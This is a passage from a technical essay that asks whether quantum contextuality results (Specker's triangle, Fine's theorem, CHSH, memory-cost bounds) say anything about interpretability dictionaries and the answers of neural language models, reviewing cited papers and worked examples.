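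A cycle makes contextuality possible but does not guarantee it. For example, three independent fair coins fit the triangle's contexts, and their joint distribution is a global section. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) proves that the triangle is a minimal contextual scenario, in that removing any measurement, context or outcome from it makes contextuality impossible.

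Since the theorem depends only on how the contexts overlap, it also limits correlations stronger than any in quantum theory. Barbosa (2014), in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages*, used it to explain why Alice can't exceed the CHSH limit with two Bobs at once. Suppose the first Bob measures b and the second measures b′. The Bobs have different particles, so both can measure on the same trial. This leaves only two contexts: {a, b, b′} and {a′, b, b′}. Two contexts can't form a cycle, so a joint distribution exists and the CHSH value for this arrangement is at most 2. The same holds if the Bobs swap measurements. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms shows that the average of Alice's CHSH values with the two Bobs is at most 2.

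### The same problem in databases

Abramsky (2012), in *Relational Databases and Bell's Theorem*, found that database researchers had studied the gluing problem independently. Suppose a clinic has three nurses, Ann, Bea and Cleo, and keeps a table for each pair. Each table lists the combinations of "on duty" and "off duty" that occurred last month. All three tables have the same two rows: the first nurse on and the second off, or the reverse. The tables agree that each nurse was sometimes on duty and sometimes off. But joining the Ann and Bea table with the Bea and Cleo table gives only "Ann on, Bea off, Cleo on" and "Ann off, Bea on, Cleo off". The Ann and Cleo table excludes both, so no three-column table can produce all three pair tables.

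This is Specker's triangle without probabilities. Nothing about it is mysterious, since a manager who finds such tables can conclude that they contain an error or cover different days. Abramsky's translation between the two fields is exact:

| Databases | Contextuality |
|---|---|
| column | measurement |
| the set of columns in one table | context |
| row | section |
| tables that agree on shared columns | compatible family |
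| universal relation (one table that yields all the others) | global section |
| acyclic design | Vorob'ev's condition |

Ordinary databases record only whether a row is present, so they can show logical and strong contextuality but not probabilistic contextuality. Hardy's table is a small database without a universal relation, while Bell's table has one once we replace its probabilities with "possible" and "impossible". Deciding whether a universal relation exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

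### Cohomology, and what it misses

Searching through complete assignments is slow, so *The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky, Mansfield and Barbosa, 2011) proposes a test that solves linear equations instead. The test uses cohomology, a set of algebraic tools for detecting obstructions to gluing.

The test can show that a possible section s doesn't extend to a complete assignment. We first choose a possible section in each of the other contexts that agrees with s wherever they overlap. No-signalling guarantees that such choices exist. We then record where the chosen sections disagree with one another, and try to cancel these disagreements by adding or subtracting whole-number multiples of other possible sections, without changing anything on the overlaps with s. The obstruction γ(s) is zero exactly when the cancellation succeeds. If s extends to a complete assignment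 that is possible in every context, γ(s) is zero, so a non-zero γ(s) proves contextuality.

In the triangle, let s be "A yes, B no". The choices that agree with it are "B no, C yes" and "A yes, C no", which disagree about C. The only other possible section over {B, C} is "B yes, C no", and no combination of the two possible sections changes C while leaving B alone. Similarly, no combination of the sections over {A, C} changes C while leaving A alone. The disagreement therefore can't be cancelled, so γ(s) is not zero. Abramsky, Mansfield and Barbosa also found non-zero obstructions for the PR box, the three-particle state, the Peres–Mermin square and the 18-direction proof. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) extends these results to a class of "all-versus-nothing" arguments, in which the possible outcomes satisfy equations that have no common solution.

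However, a zero obstruction does not prove that a model is non-contextual. In Hardy's table, the outcome a = 0, b = 0, which we call s, extends to no complete assignment. We can choose a′ = 1, b = 0 in the third row and a′ = 1, b′ = 0 in the fourth. In the second row, the only possible outcome that agrees with s is a = 0, b′ = 1, which disagrees with the fourth row about b′. We can remove this disagreement by adding "a = 1, b′ = 0" to the second row's choice and subtracting "a = 1, b′ = 1", both of which are possible outcomes. Their effects on a cancel, but the value of b′ changes from 1 to 0, so γ(s) is zero. The combination still corresponds to no assignment of values, because it contains "minus one" of an outcome.

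The inventors of the test knew about this failure, but conjectured that the test would detect every case of strong contextuality if the contexts were sufficiently symmetric and connected. Carù (2017), in *On the Cohomology of Contextuality*, disproved the conjecture with a counterexample that has the same four contexts as Bell's experiment, but four outcomes per measurement instead of two. No section in it extends to a complete assignment, yet every section has zero obstruction. Carù calls such cases false positives, but *Comparing two cohomological obstructions for contextuality* (2022) calls them false negatives, which is the right term for a test that misses contextuality. That paper also proves that a rival topological test misses the same cases, since its obstruction vanishes whenever this one does. *Towards a complete cohomology invariant for non-locality and contextuality* (2018) traces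 most known misses to the pattern in Hardy's table, where one context contributes two sections with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, and develops a strategy for excluding that pattern.

### Sheaves in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually use "sheaf" for a different construction, in which each node and edge of a graph has its own vector space and a linear map carries vectors from a node to each edge it touches. Two neighbouring nodes agree if their vectors are mapped to the same point in the space of the edge between them. Otherwise, the distance between the two points measures their disagreement. Lo and colleagues list applications ranging from signal processing to graph neural networks, which learn from data arranged as a graph.

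Local data are contextual when they agree on every overlap but do not come from any global section. A disagreement on an overlap is therefore not by itself contextuality, and in a physics experiment it would be signalling. Vectors on a graph that agree along every edge already form a global section, so they cannot be contextual in this sense. To demonstrate contextuality in a network, a researcher would need a probability distribution for each context, evidence that these distributions agree on their overlaps, and a proof that no joint distribution reproduces them all.

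## Do the assumptions behind the quantum theorems hold for neural networks?

The sheaf-theoretic definitions require a set of measurements, outcomes and contexts. These come from the physics for a pair of particles, but researchers have to choose them for a neural network, and whether the quantum theorems apply depends largely on that choice.

### Measurements, contexts and outcomes

For activations, the obvious measurement is to read one feature at one layer. The outcome is "active" or "inactive", and it is random because the researcher samples the text at random.

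The word "context" could then mean two things. In the physics sense, a context is a set of features that a researcher can read together on one input. Every feature at a layer is a function of the same activation, so the researcher can read all of them at once. There is therefore only one context, and its table of frequencies is already a global section.

In interpretability, a context is usually the surrounding text or the subject area, such as conversation or code. The researcher can read the same full list of features in each. Two contexts with the same measurements overlap completely, so they are compatible only if their tables are identical. If the tables for conversation and code are identical, that table is the global section, and any difference between them is signalling. Contextuality can arise only if the researcher reads different, overlapping sets of features in different contexts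 and ignores the rest.

Javidnia uses "context" in a third sense. He sorts a layer's activations into clusters, gives each cluster its own local features and compares neighbouring clusters on the samples they share. This construction has no table of outcome probabilities, so the quantum theorems neither support nor undermine it.

Experiments on a model's answers to prompts look more like Bell's experiment. Agostino and colleagues give a model a sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", along with a short persona. "You are a foreign surgeon" and "You are a bus driver" serve as Alice's two settings, while a sales executive and someone haunted by past mistakes serve as Bob's. The outcome is how the model interprets a word. A second call to a model matches that interpretation to one of the word's two most common senses, which count as +1 and −1.

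Lo and colleagues start from Specker's triangle instead. They tell BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, that there is an apple and a strawberry, and ask it to complete sentences such as "The ___ is red and the same one is round". The measurements are three adjectives (red, round and sweet), the contexts are the three pairs of adjectives, and the outcomes are the two nouns. BERT fills only one blank per sentence, and the wording ("the same one" or "the other one") then determines the second outcome.

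| | Bell's experiment | Activations | Answers to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | spin of one particle along one direction | reading one feature at one layer | asking which sense or noun the model picks |
| Outcome | 0 or 1 | active or inactive | the sense or noun |
| Context | one choice by Alice and one by Bob | the surrounding text or subject area | a pair of personas or adjectives |
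| Source of chance | the quantum state | the choice of text | the model's output probabilities |
| Obstacle to measuring everything together | operators that do not commute | none | one prompt cannot contain every version of the instructions |

### Joint recording and copying

The main objection to applying the theorems to neural networks is that networks have no truly incompatible measurements, meaning measurements that exclude one another. Lo and colleagues themselves write that a global explanation can fail only in systems with incompatible observables. *Contextuality without incompatibility* (2021) also states that contextuality in Kochen and Specker's sense requires incompatibility, although it studies a broader definition that does not.

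Activations are easy to record together. The note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* says that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, and can later return to the same neurons. Once they have stored the activation x for a text, they can compute every strength f_i(x) from it, and computing one does not disturb the others. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2014) state in *Contextuality is About Identity of Random Variables* that random variables have a joint distribution exactly when all of them are functions of a single random variable. Here that variable is the randomly drawn text.

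Comparing prompts also requires copying the model, because one prompt cannot contain only the surgeon's instructions and only the bus driver's. A researcher can copy the weights and run one copy on each prompt. Each answer depends on the prompt and on the random numbers that select the words. If every copy uses the same random numbers, all the answers are functions of those numbers, so they too have a joint distribution.

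Quantum systems allow neither joint recording nor copying. If Alice could copy her particle exactly, including its correlations with Bob's, she could measure a on the original and a′ on the copy. If Bob did the same, every trial would yield four values, and S could not exceed 2. The no-broadcasting theorem, which concerns the quantum counterpart of copying, rules out such copies. *No-broadcasting characterizes operational contextuality* (Jokinen, Weilenmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad definition of contextuality, every proof that quantum theory is contextual is equivalent to a proof of no-broadcasting. *A comonadic view of simulation and quantum resources* (Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for empirical models. Classical operations can turn one copy of a model into two independent copies only if the model is non-contextual.

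*Classically Realizable Incompatibility* (2026) shows that ordinary systems can imitate incompatibility. For instance, a chat service might let an auditor ask only one of two questions per session. But anyone with the weights can get around this limit on access.

Agostino and colleagues' protocol already relies on copies of the model. Each trial runs four independent instances, one per setting, with no shared state. If each instance contributed a single score of +1 or −1, every trial would supply a complete assignment, and averaging the products could not give an S above 2. A higher value would have to come from the way the scores are combined. Agostino and colleagues calculate the correlations with a matrix formula from quantum mechanics instead of averaging the products directly.

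### What Fine's theorem implies

In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that a table satisfying no-signalling has a joint distribution if and only if it satisfies all eight CHSH inequalities. There are eight because the minus sign in S can go in front of any of the four correlations, and each of the four resulting sums must be at least −2 and at most 2. The less obvious part of the theorem is that the inequalities are sufficient. *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (Halliwell, 2014) explains the theorem for Bell's experiment.

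*Fine's theorem, noncontextuality, and correlations in Specker's scenario* (2014) gives a version for any set of measurements. It matches Abramsky and Brandenburger's result that a joint distribution exists exactly when a context-independent hidden-variable model does. One direction is immediate: let the hidden state λ be the complete assignment itself. Conversely, if the outcomes k_i are independent given λ, then

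P(k_1, …, k_N) = Σ P(λ) P(k_1 | λ) ⋯ P(k_N | λ), summed over every λ

is a joint distribution that reproduces every table.

In a neural network, the recorded activation serves as the hidden variable λ, so λ is observed. Each feature is a fixed function of that activation. Features read from a single collection of texts therefore have a joint distribution, and by Fine's theorem they satisfy every Bell inequality, even if they depend heavily on the surrounding words.

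This guarantee requires P(λ) to be the same in every context. To see what can happen otherwise, suppose a layer has four features, a, a′, b and b′, with perpendicular directions and fixed meanings. A researcher tests each of Bell's four pairs on a different collection of texts. In the first three collections, half of the texts have both features of the pair and half have neither. In the fourth, for a′ and b′, half have only a′ and half have only b′. Every feature is active in half of the texts wherever it is tested, so the tables satisfy no-signalling. Yet S = 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, which makes the tables as contextual as those of a PR box, even though a perfect global dictionary exists by construction. Contextual tables therefore do not rule out a global dictionary when the contexts contain different inputs.

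Sienicki (2026) raises a related objection to *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), which reports that answers from language models violate Bell's inequalities and concludes that no single classical probability space can contain them. He points out that when the settings x and y are part of the prompt, the model's internal state λ typically depends on them, so Bell's assumption that P(λ | x, y) = P(λ) may fail. He accepts that the answers may have no single context-independent description but rejects the inference to entanglement.

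He adds that a proper test would need isolated instances for Alice and Bob, settings chosen at random by an outside source, and repeated trials. If the instances run on an ordinary computer, do not communicate, and draw their random numbers independently of the settings, they have all three properties from which Ding and Sabry derive the limit of 2. Only sampling error could then take S above 2.

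Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), who co-wrote the paper that Sienicki criticised, agree in their reply that future experiments need stricter controls. They do not take the vector spaces inside language models to be quantum state spaces, and they consider the relation between the two an open problem. Their claim is about how to model the answers, so applying it to the directions in a dictionary would require a further argument.

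### When is a feature the same feature?

The argument from copying has a gap, because it provides a joint distribution over context-labelled variables, such as "feature f in conversation" and "feature f in code", but a global dictionary needs one over context-free features, where "feature f" is the same variable in both contexts. *Contextuality-by-Default* (2015) explains that a joint distribution over context-labelled variables always exists, since one can treat the variables from different contexts as independent. Such a distribution exists even for Bell's experiment, which is still contextual.

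Dzhafarov and Kujala consider this question of identity the core of contextuality. *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* (Dzhafarov and Kon, 2017) applies it to Bell's experiment. Each of the four measurements occurs in two contexts, so there are eight labelled variables, and classical probability puts no limit on S. The limit of 2 appears only if the two versions of each measurement must be equal with probability 1.

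A short calculation shows how often the versions would have to differ in Bell's table. A trial in which all of them match contributes +2 or −2 to S, and any other trial contributes at most 4. If m is the share of trials with at least one mismatch, then

S ≤ 2(1 − m) + 4m = 2 + 2m

Since S = 2.5, at least a quarter of the trials must contain a mismatch.

*Semantic Sections* (2026) raises the corresponding doubt about networks. It objects that dictionary methods treat each feature they find as the same object in every context, and proposes replacing these features with local ones linked by rules for translating between contexts.

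Defenders of dictionaries can partly answer this by pointing out that a sparse autoencoder defines feature f by the same formula in conversation and in code, so the readout is identical by definition. But the readout may not track the same property of the text in both.

Differences in how often an atom is active can rule out treating it as the same variable in two contexts, even before contextuality becomes relevant. Dzhafarov and Kujala point out that two labelled variables can be equal with probability 1 only if they have the same distribution. Suppose an atom is active on 10% of tokens in conversation and 30% of tokens in code. The atom's state will then differ in at least 20% of pairs, no matter how a researcher pairs tokens from the two contexts. The two frequencies are enough to show this, without any correlations or Bell inequalities.

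But different frequencies do not show that the atom has changed its meaning. A thermometer gives higher readings in summer and still measures temperature. Similarly, an atom for "is in French" should be active more often in a French newspaper than in an English one. To test its meaning, a researcher has to hold the property fixed and compare

P(atom active | property present, context)

across contexts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes atoms that behave differently on this kind of test. One atom should have responded to the word "coffee" on its own, according to its label, but responded only with the right words around it. Another, labelled as tracking mentions of coffee, depended very little on context. The first atom is evidence of a wrong label or an unstable meaning, and neither requires contextuality.

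The answers of language models have the same problem. The tables of Lo and colleagues would agree on their overlaps only if BERT gave each noun a probability of exactly one half in every sentence. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports signalling in the pronouns that models choose. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), which introduced the persona test, warns that a CHSH value above 2 may come from such direct influences. Researchers have proposed corrections for signalling, but these depend on measuring it properly first. Ding and Sabry show that a check in separate experiments can miss signalling in the run that produced S, so the check should use the records from that run.

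### One direction with two meanings

Context labels can also repair a dictionary. In an invented example, a layer computes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₂ is 1 for a sports report and −1 for a court report. x₁ is 1 if a sports report mentions an injury or a court report mentions an appeal, and 0 otherwise. The x₁ direction therefore means "injury" in sports reports and "appeal" in court reports.

A dictionary with one atom for each of the four possible activations removes the ambiguity:

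| Meaning of the atom | Direction | Formula for its strength |
|---|---|---|
| sports report with an injury | (1, 1) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| sports report without an injury | (0, 1) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
| court report with an appeal | (1, −1) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) |
| court report without an appeal | (0, −1) | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) |

Each formula gives 1 for its own activation and 0 for the other three. The dictionary is exact, needs only one active atom per text, and gives every atom a fixed meaning. Its formulas have the same form as an ordinary sparse autoencoder's encoder.

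The repair works only because x₂ records the context. Without x₂, injuries and appeals would produce identical activations, and no dictionary for this layer could separate them. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread compares activations to a program's memory, where a reverse engineer has to work out what each position represents. If a program reuses a location, storing a price there at one stage and a date at another, the engineer can still describe the program completely by naming both the location and the stage.

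The number of extra atoms depends on how many directions change their meaning and in how many contexts. In the example, a smaller dictionary would have three atoms: (1, 0) for "injury or appeal", (0, 1) for "sports report" and (0, −1) for "court report". It would need up to two active atoms per text, and the meaning of (1, 0) would depend on which of the other two is active.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions, each with a different meaning in each of 100 contexts. A dictionary with a separate atom for each meaning would need 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 atoms, plus 100 for the contexts themselves. A dictionary of shared directions and context labels would need only 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. However, to interpret an active shared atom, a person must still look up its meaning in the current context, and the table of meanings has 100,000 entries.

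The usual training penalty may favour the larger dictionary. If all atoms have length 1, a single context-specific atom describes the activation (1, 1) with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, while the two shared atoms need a total strength of 2.

A dictionary of 100,000 atoms is feasible, since Peng and colleagues trained larger ones. That is the most these numbers would require, and fewer might be enough because many directions might keep their meaning in every context. But the dictionary becomes impractically large if contexts combine freely. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is formal or contains code, produce about a million contexts. If 1,000 directions changed their meaning in every one, the dictionary would need about a billion context-specific atoms.

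A claim that no global dictionary exists must therefore specify what it rules out. Agostino and colleagues reject fixed meanings for "internal states". If an internal state is the complete set of activations at a layer, their claim is false, because with fixed weights the same set always leads to the same output probabilities. Even the trivial dictionary with one atom per activation could reproduce those probabilities. The claim could still be true of individual directions in a dictionary of limited size.

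Such a claim needs to specify the kind of readout and the test for whether an atom has kept its meaning, as well as limits on size, sparsity and error. With these limits, even the small example yields an impossibility. Suppose that strengths cannot be negative, and that "injury" and "appeal" must each have an atom that is active for nothing else. Three atoms are then too few, because the third would have to describe both (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Three atoms are enough if the readout allows negative strengths.

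To derive a minimum size from a contextual table, a critic needs a theorem that connects contextuality to memory, because a CHSH value alone gives no information about the number of atoms. *k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* (2025) contains theorems of this kind.

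## What does it cost to describe a contextual system with one model?

A classical model can reproduce any contextual table if it stores which context it is in, because it can then use a different joint distribution in each context. Contextuality therefore sets a minimum on the memory a classical description needs. Physicists have calculated this minimum for several quantum systems, and machine-learning researchers have used similar arguments to derive limits on sequence models. These results concern the number of states a model can be in, not the number of atoms in a dictionary.

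### The Peres–Mermin square as a machine with memory

Suppose an experimenter measures entries of the Peres–Mermin square one after another on the same two particles. No fixed values satisfy all six product rules, so a classical system that imitates the particles must change its internal state during some sequences. Trandafir, Kelleher and Cabello (2025) explain in *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables* that the memory this requires must be in the measured system, not in the equipment, because the quantum predictions hold even if the experimenter uses a new device for every measurement.

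Kleinmann, Gühne and colleagues (2010), in *Memory cost of quantum contextuality*, worked out how many internal states such a system needs. They treated it as an automaton that receives a measurement, outputs +1 or −1, and may then move to another state. Three states are enough. The table gives the automaton's outputs for the three entries in each row of the square, with an arrow wherever a measurement changes the state:

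| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +, +, (+ → 2) | +, (+ → 1), + | +, −, − |
| Row 2 | +, +, (+ → 3) | −, +, − | (+ → 1), +, + |
| Row 3 | +, +, + | −, (− → 3), + | (− → 2), −, + |

The fixed answers in each state break exactly one of the six rules, but the error doesn't appear in the outputs because the automaton changes state between measurements. In state 1, every answer is +, so the product of column 3 would be +1 instead of −1. But measuring the top entry of that column moves the automaton to state 2, where the middle entry is −. The three outputs then multiply to −1, as quantum theory requires.

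Kleinmann and colleagues proved that two states are too few, so the automaton needs at least three, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of memory. It needs more memory if it has to reproduce more predictions. For example, if the automaton starts in state 1 and the experimenter measures X₂, X₁X₂, Y₁X₂ and X₂ again, the outputs are +, +, − and −. In quantum theory, the two results for X₂ must match, because both measurements in between are compatible with X₂. An automaton that also meets this kind of requirement needs four states, or 2 bits. One that reproduces every prediction quantum theory makes with certainty, for every sequence of the nine measurements, needs more than four states, and ten are enough.

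Two particles allow 15 measurements of this type, six of single spins and nine of products. Kleinmann and colleagues proved that 2 bits of memory are not enough to simulate all 15, and Trandafir and colleagues raised the minimum to six states, or about 2.58 bits. Two such particles can store at most 2 bits of retrievable classical information, so the classical simulation needs more memory than the particles can carry. However, the proof by Kleinmann and colleagues uses sequences that include incompatible measurements, such as X₁X₂ and Y₁X₂ above. In *Memory cost for simulating all quantum correlations of the Peres-Mermin scenario*, Fagundes and Kleinmann (2016) still considered it an open question whether sequences of mutually compatible measurements could require more than 2 bits.

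### How the cost grows

*Contextuality bounds the efficiency of classical simulation of quantum processes* (Karanjai, Wallman and Bartlett, 2018) extended the analysis to n particles and all measurements that are products of X, Y and Z. A simulation can save memory by letting one internal state stand for several quantum states, but contextuality limits this sharing.

One internal state of a simulation cannot stand for every member of a set of quantum states if some measurement, whatever its outcome, turns two members into states that a further measurement can tell apart with certainty. If it did, the simulation would still be in an internal state that stands for both after the first measurement, and it would have to give two different answers to the further one. Karanjai and colleagues showed that a proof of contextuality can supply a suitable first measurement.

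Two particles have 60 quantum states to represent, and at most five can share an internal state, so a simulation needs at least 12 internal states. For n particles the minimum is roughly n(n − 1)/2 bits, so no method can do better than quadratic growth. The standard method, the Gottesman–Knill algorithm, uses n(2n + 1) bits, which is also quadratic. A similar family of measurements without contextuality can be simulated with memory that grows only linearly.

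These amounts are small by computing standards. For 100 particles, the minimum is about 4,950 bits, less than a kilobyte. The bound applies to simulations that never produce an outcome quantum theory forbids and whose internal state does not depend on which measurements come later. It does not cover programs that directly calculate the probabilities of a known experiment.

### Strong k-contextuality

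*k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* generalises strong contextuality, in which no complete assignment of values is possible in every context. A table is *strongly k-contextual* if, however the contexts are divided into k groups, at least one group has no complete assignment that is possible in all of its contexts. Strong contextuality is the case k = 1, and a table's contextuality number is the largest k for which it is strongly k-contextual.

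Specker's triangle is strongly 1-contextual but not strongly 2-contextual. The assignment "A yes, B no, C yes" is possible in both {A, B} and {B, C}, and "A yes, B yes, C no" is possible in {A, C}. Mixing each assignment equally with the one with every answer reversed gives a global model that reproduces the exact probabilities in those contexts. Two global models are therefore enough, along with one bit of context to choose between them.

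A hidden Markov model is always in one of m hidden states and draws each output and its next state from probabilities that depend on its current state and input. By the theorem, such a model needs at least k hidden states to reproduce a strongly (k − 1)-contextual table with finite error. In outline, each hidden state has one fixed way of responding, whichever context led to it. We can therefore group the contexts by a hidden state they lead to, and the contexts in each group must share a possible assignment. With fewer than k hidden states there would be fewer than k groups, which the definition of strong (k − 1)-contextuality rules out.

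The smallest model of the triangle has two hidden states. One such model outputs yes in one state and no in the other, switches states after every answer, and starts in a state chosen by a fair coin. It reproduces all three tables, but it would give opposite answers if someone asked the same question twice in a row.

"Finite error" is a strict condition because error is measured by relative entropy, which becomes infinite if the model gives a nonzero probability to an outcome that never occurs in the table. An ordinary language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it could have infinite error however much memory it had. The theorem also sets no limit on a model that is allowed to produce a forbidden outcome once in a million trials.

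The paper's main example is a translation task. "That bat is black" becomes "Ese murciélago es negro" after a sentence about a zoo and "Ese bate es negro" after a sentence about baseball. No single translation is correct in both contexts, so a program that translates word by word needs at least two hidden states. The example shows the memory needed for ordinary context-sensitivity, not for contextuality. Both contexts contain the words "that bat is black", but the translations differ, which is signalling and violates the paper's requirement that overlapping contexts agree. If they did agree, a global section would exist by Vorob'ev's theorem, because two contexts cannot form a cycle.

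The experiments have a similar problem. The researchers generated random tables with eight contexts, 100 for each contextuality number, but drew the probabilities for each measurement separately in each context. Overlapping contexts would therefore generally give different probabilities for the same measurement. They trained classical hidden Markov models and simulated quantum versions, with two to eight states, on these tables. The quantum models fitted the data better, and their advantage grew with both the contextuality number and the number of states. They acknowledge that their theorem does not predict the widening gap.

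Two further tests used structured data. The first used data from the Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger state with three to seven particles, whose contextuality number is always 1. The quantum advantage appeared only in small models and did not grow with the number of particles. In the second test, the models predicted the next n letters of DNA from the previous n, in regions that regulate genes. The estimated contextuality number rose until n = 8 and then fell, and the quantum advantage tended to grow with the estimate. This held even after the researchers padded all the sequences to 15 letters to rule out an effect of length. But the estimation method can overestimate the number and never underestimates it, so a high estimate does not guarantee that the minimum memory is high.

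### A quantum sequence model against classical ones

*Interpretable Quantum Advantage in Neural Sequence Learning* (Anschuetz, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proved a memory gap for neural networks with continuous activations. The task involves n quantum modes, which are systems with a continuous position and momentum, such as modes of light. The network receives a list of measurements on these modes and must output a list of results that the measurements could produce if made in that order. Some of the measurements form a version of the Peres–Mermin square.

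A quantum recurrent network can do this with n modes of memory. A classical network that processes the list one item at a time needs a memory of at least n(n − 3)/2 numbers, or it will give an impossible answer for some sequence of n + 2 measurements. The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers and a network that responds smoothly enough to its inputs. Without the smoothness condition, a single infinitely precise number could store any amount of information. A memory of 3,072 numbers, the size of one activation in Llama 3.2 3B, is below the minimum only when n is 80 or more.

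Anschuetz and colleagues also trained their quantum model to translate Spanish into English. At every size they tested, it fitted the data better than a GRU, a common recurrent network, and better than a quantum model without the contextual measurements. The contextual model translated "Debemos limpiar la cocina" as "We must clean the kitchen", while the GRU produced "We have to turn the right address". A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, roughly matched the largest quantum model but used quadratically more memory.

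The researchers chose translation because they saw a qualitative resemblance between ambiguous words and contextual measurements. A better translation score does not establish that Spanish sentences form a contextual table. The researchers also simulated the quantum model on an ordinary computer, using memory proportional to n², so the program with the better score was classical.

### Quantum-like states in ordinary networks

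Ordinary networks can also learn compact descriptions that look quantum. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained small networks to predict the next token in artificial sequences. They used four random processes:

| Process | Tokens | Smallest generator |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | classical, with three hidden states |
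| Bloch Walk | 4 | one qubit (a two-level quantum system) |
| FRDN | 2 | one three-level quantum system |
| Moon | 3 | three-dimensional, but neither classical nor quantum |

No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates the last three exactly, and no finite quantum system generates the Moon process.

In the Bloch Walk, everything that past tokens reveal about future ones fits into two coordinates, x and z, which locate a point in a disc. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the probabilities for the next token are

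P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069z, P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069z

P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069x, P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069x

An ideal predictor starts at the point in the centre of the disc, where all four tokens are equally likely. If token 0 appears, the predictor moves to the point z = 0.27, where another 0 is slightly more likely. Each further token moves it again. The predictor's current point is its *belief state*, the summary of the past that it uses to predict the future.

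The networks had four layers with 64 numbers per layer and read eight tokens at a time. For each trained network, Riechers and colleagues looked for one fixed linear map, plus a constant offset, from the activations to the ideal belief states. They found a close match for transformers and three types of recurrent network. In transformers and one of the recurrent types, they also compared the angles between recovered belief states with the angles between ideal ones. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they fitted the Bloch Walk and Moon activations to a classical model that used only the last three tokens, R² was just 0.36 to 0.56. Untrained networks gave poor fits.

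This result supports critics of a simple classical picture. No finite list of mutually exclusive hidden states can describe the Bloch Walk process exactly, and a researcher who used such a list to describe the network would miss the disc in its activations.

But it also supports the case for a global description. The same linear map works after every sequence of tokens, so x and z mean the same thing in every context. If strengths cannot be negative, four atoms (for left, right, up and down) can describe any point in the disc, with at most two active at once. Rotating all four atoms by the same angle gives another dictionary that fits just as well, so a global dictionary of the disc exists but is not unique. However, these atoms describe only the belief state, and the rest of the activation may need others.

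The experiment does not test for contextuality. Each process is a single probability distribution over token sequences, so a joint distribution exists. The networks are also finite classical machines, and they approximate the processes to the precision of their arithmetic. The claim that no finite classical generator exists applies only to exact reproduction of sequences of any length.

Networks also could not imitate large quantum systems this way. A quantum system with d levels may need d² numbers. Ten qubits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 levels, so they could require about a million numbers.

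### Kim's argument about a single state

Song-Ju Kim has tried to derive a memory cost from the requirement that one internal state keep its meaning in every context, which is close to what a global dictionary promises. Kim (2026), in *Contextuality as an External Bookkeeping Cost under Fixed Shared-State Semantics*, considers classical simulations in which a label m carries all the dependence on context:

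P(y | c) = Σ η(m | c) τ(y | m), summed over every m

The context c determines how likely each label is, and the label alone determines how likely each outcome y is. The cost is the smallest possible mutual information between context and label, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. Kim proves that this cost is positive whenever the value of a suitable linear test, similar to a Bell inequality, exceeds its limit for tables with zero cost.

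A table has zero cost only if its outcome probabilities are the same in every context. The label could be a copy of the outcome, so the minimum cost is exactly the mutual information between context and outcome. If a response has probability 0.8 in one context and 0.2 in another, and the contexts are equally common, the cost is 0.28 bits, even though the response is not contextual. For Specker's triangle, the cost is zero if we record the answers in the order the questions were asked, because all three tables then contain "yes, no" half the time and "no, yes" half the time. Kim's cost therefore measures context-sensitivity, and it can be zero for a strongly contextual system.

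A companion paper makes a more limited claim. Kim (2026), in *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models*, starts from an internal state S that a researcher has chosen. If an extra variable M carries all the remaining influence of the context C on the response O, then

I(C; O | S) ≤ I(C; M | S) ≤ H(M | S)

Once S is known, the left-hand side is the number of bits that context and response still share, and the right-hand side is the remaining uncertainty about M. So M has to carry at least as much information about the context as the response reveals. Kim states that a positive value is not a test of Kochen–Specker contextuality and does not measure the size of the state space. The bound does not apply if the model uses a richer state or gives the response rule direct access to the context.

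For a network, the result depends on what the researcher chooses as S. If S is the complete set of activations at a layer, the output probabilities depend on nothing else, so the left-hand side is zero. If S is a single direction, the bound can be informative. In the earlier example, x₁ = 1 means an injury in a sports report and an appeal in a court report. Suppose the two kinds of report are equally common when x₁ = 1, and the network has to output whether the text mentions an injury. It then needs one bit from another part of the activation, and x₂ supplies that bit.

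### From states to atoms

A minimum number of hidden states gives only a weak limit on the size of a dictionary, because a few atoms can form many combinations. Suppose that a table requires a million hidden states, and that a dictionary has to represent each one by a different pattern of atoms that are either on or off. The number of atoms it needs depends on how many can be active at once:

| Most atoms active at once (K) | Fewest atoms needed (M) |
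|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 1,414 |
| no limit | 20 |

Even fewer atoms could be enough if their strengths were graded. Real activations also have far more possible states than these theorems require. If each of the 3,072 entries in a Llama 3.2 3B activation is a 16-bit number, the activation has 49,152 bits, enough for 2⁴⁹¹⁵² different states.

The bounds also do not require the atoms to mean anything. The 20 atoms in the last row of the table could be the binary digits of a serial number for the hidden state, which an auditor could not interpret. The much larger counts in the previous section came from requiring every atom to keep one meaning in every context. Because the memory bounds count every distinguishable state, a critic who wants to show that contextuality limits useful dictionaries would need a different theorem, one that counts only atoms with stable meanings.

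## Do the answers of language models show contextuality?

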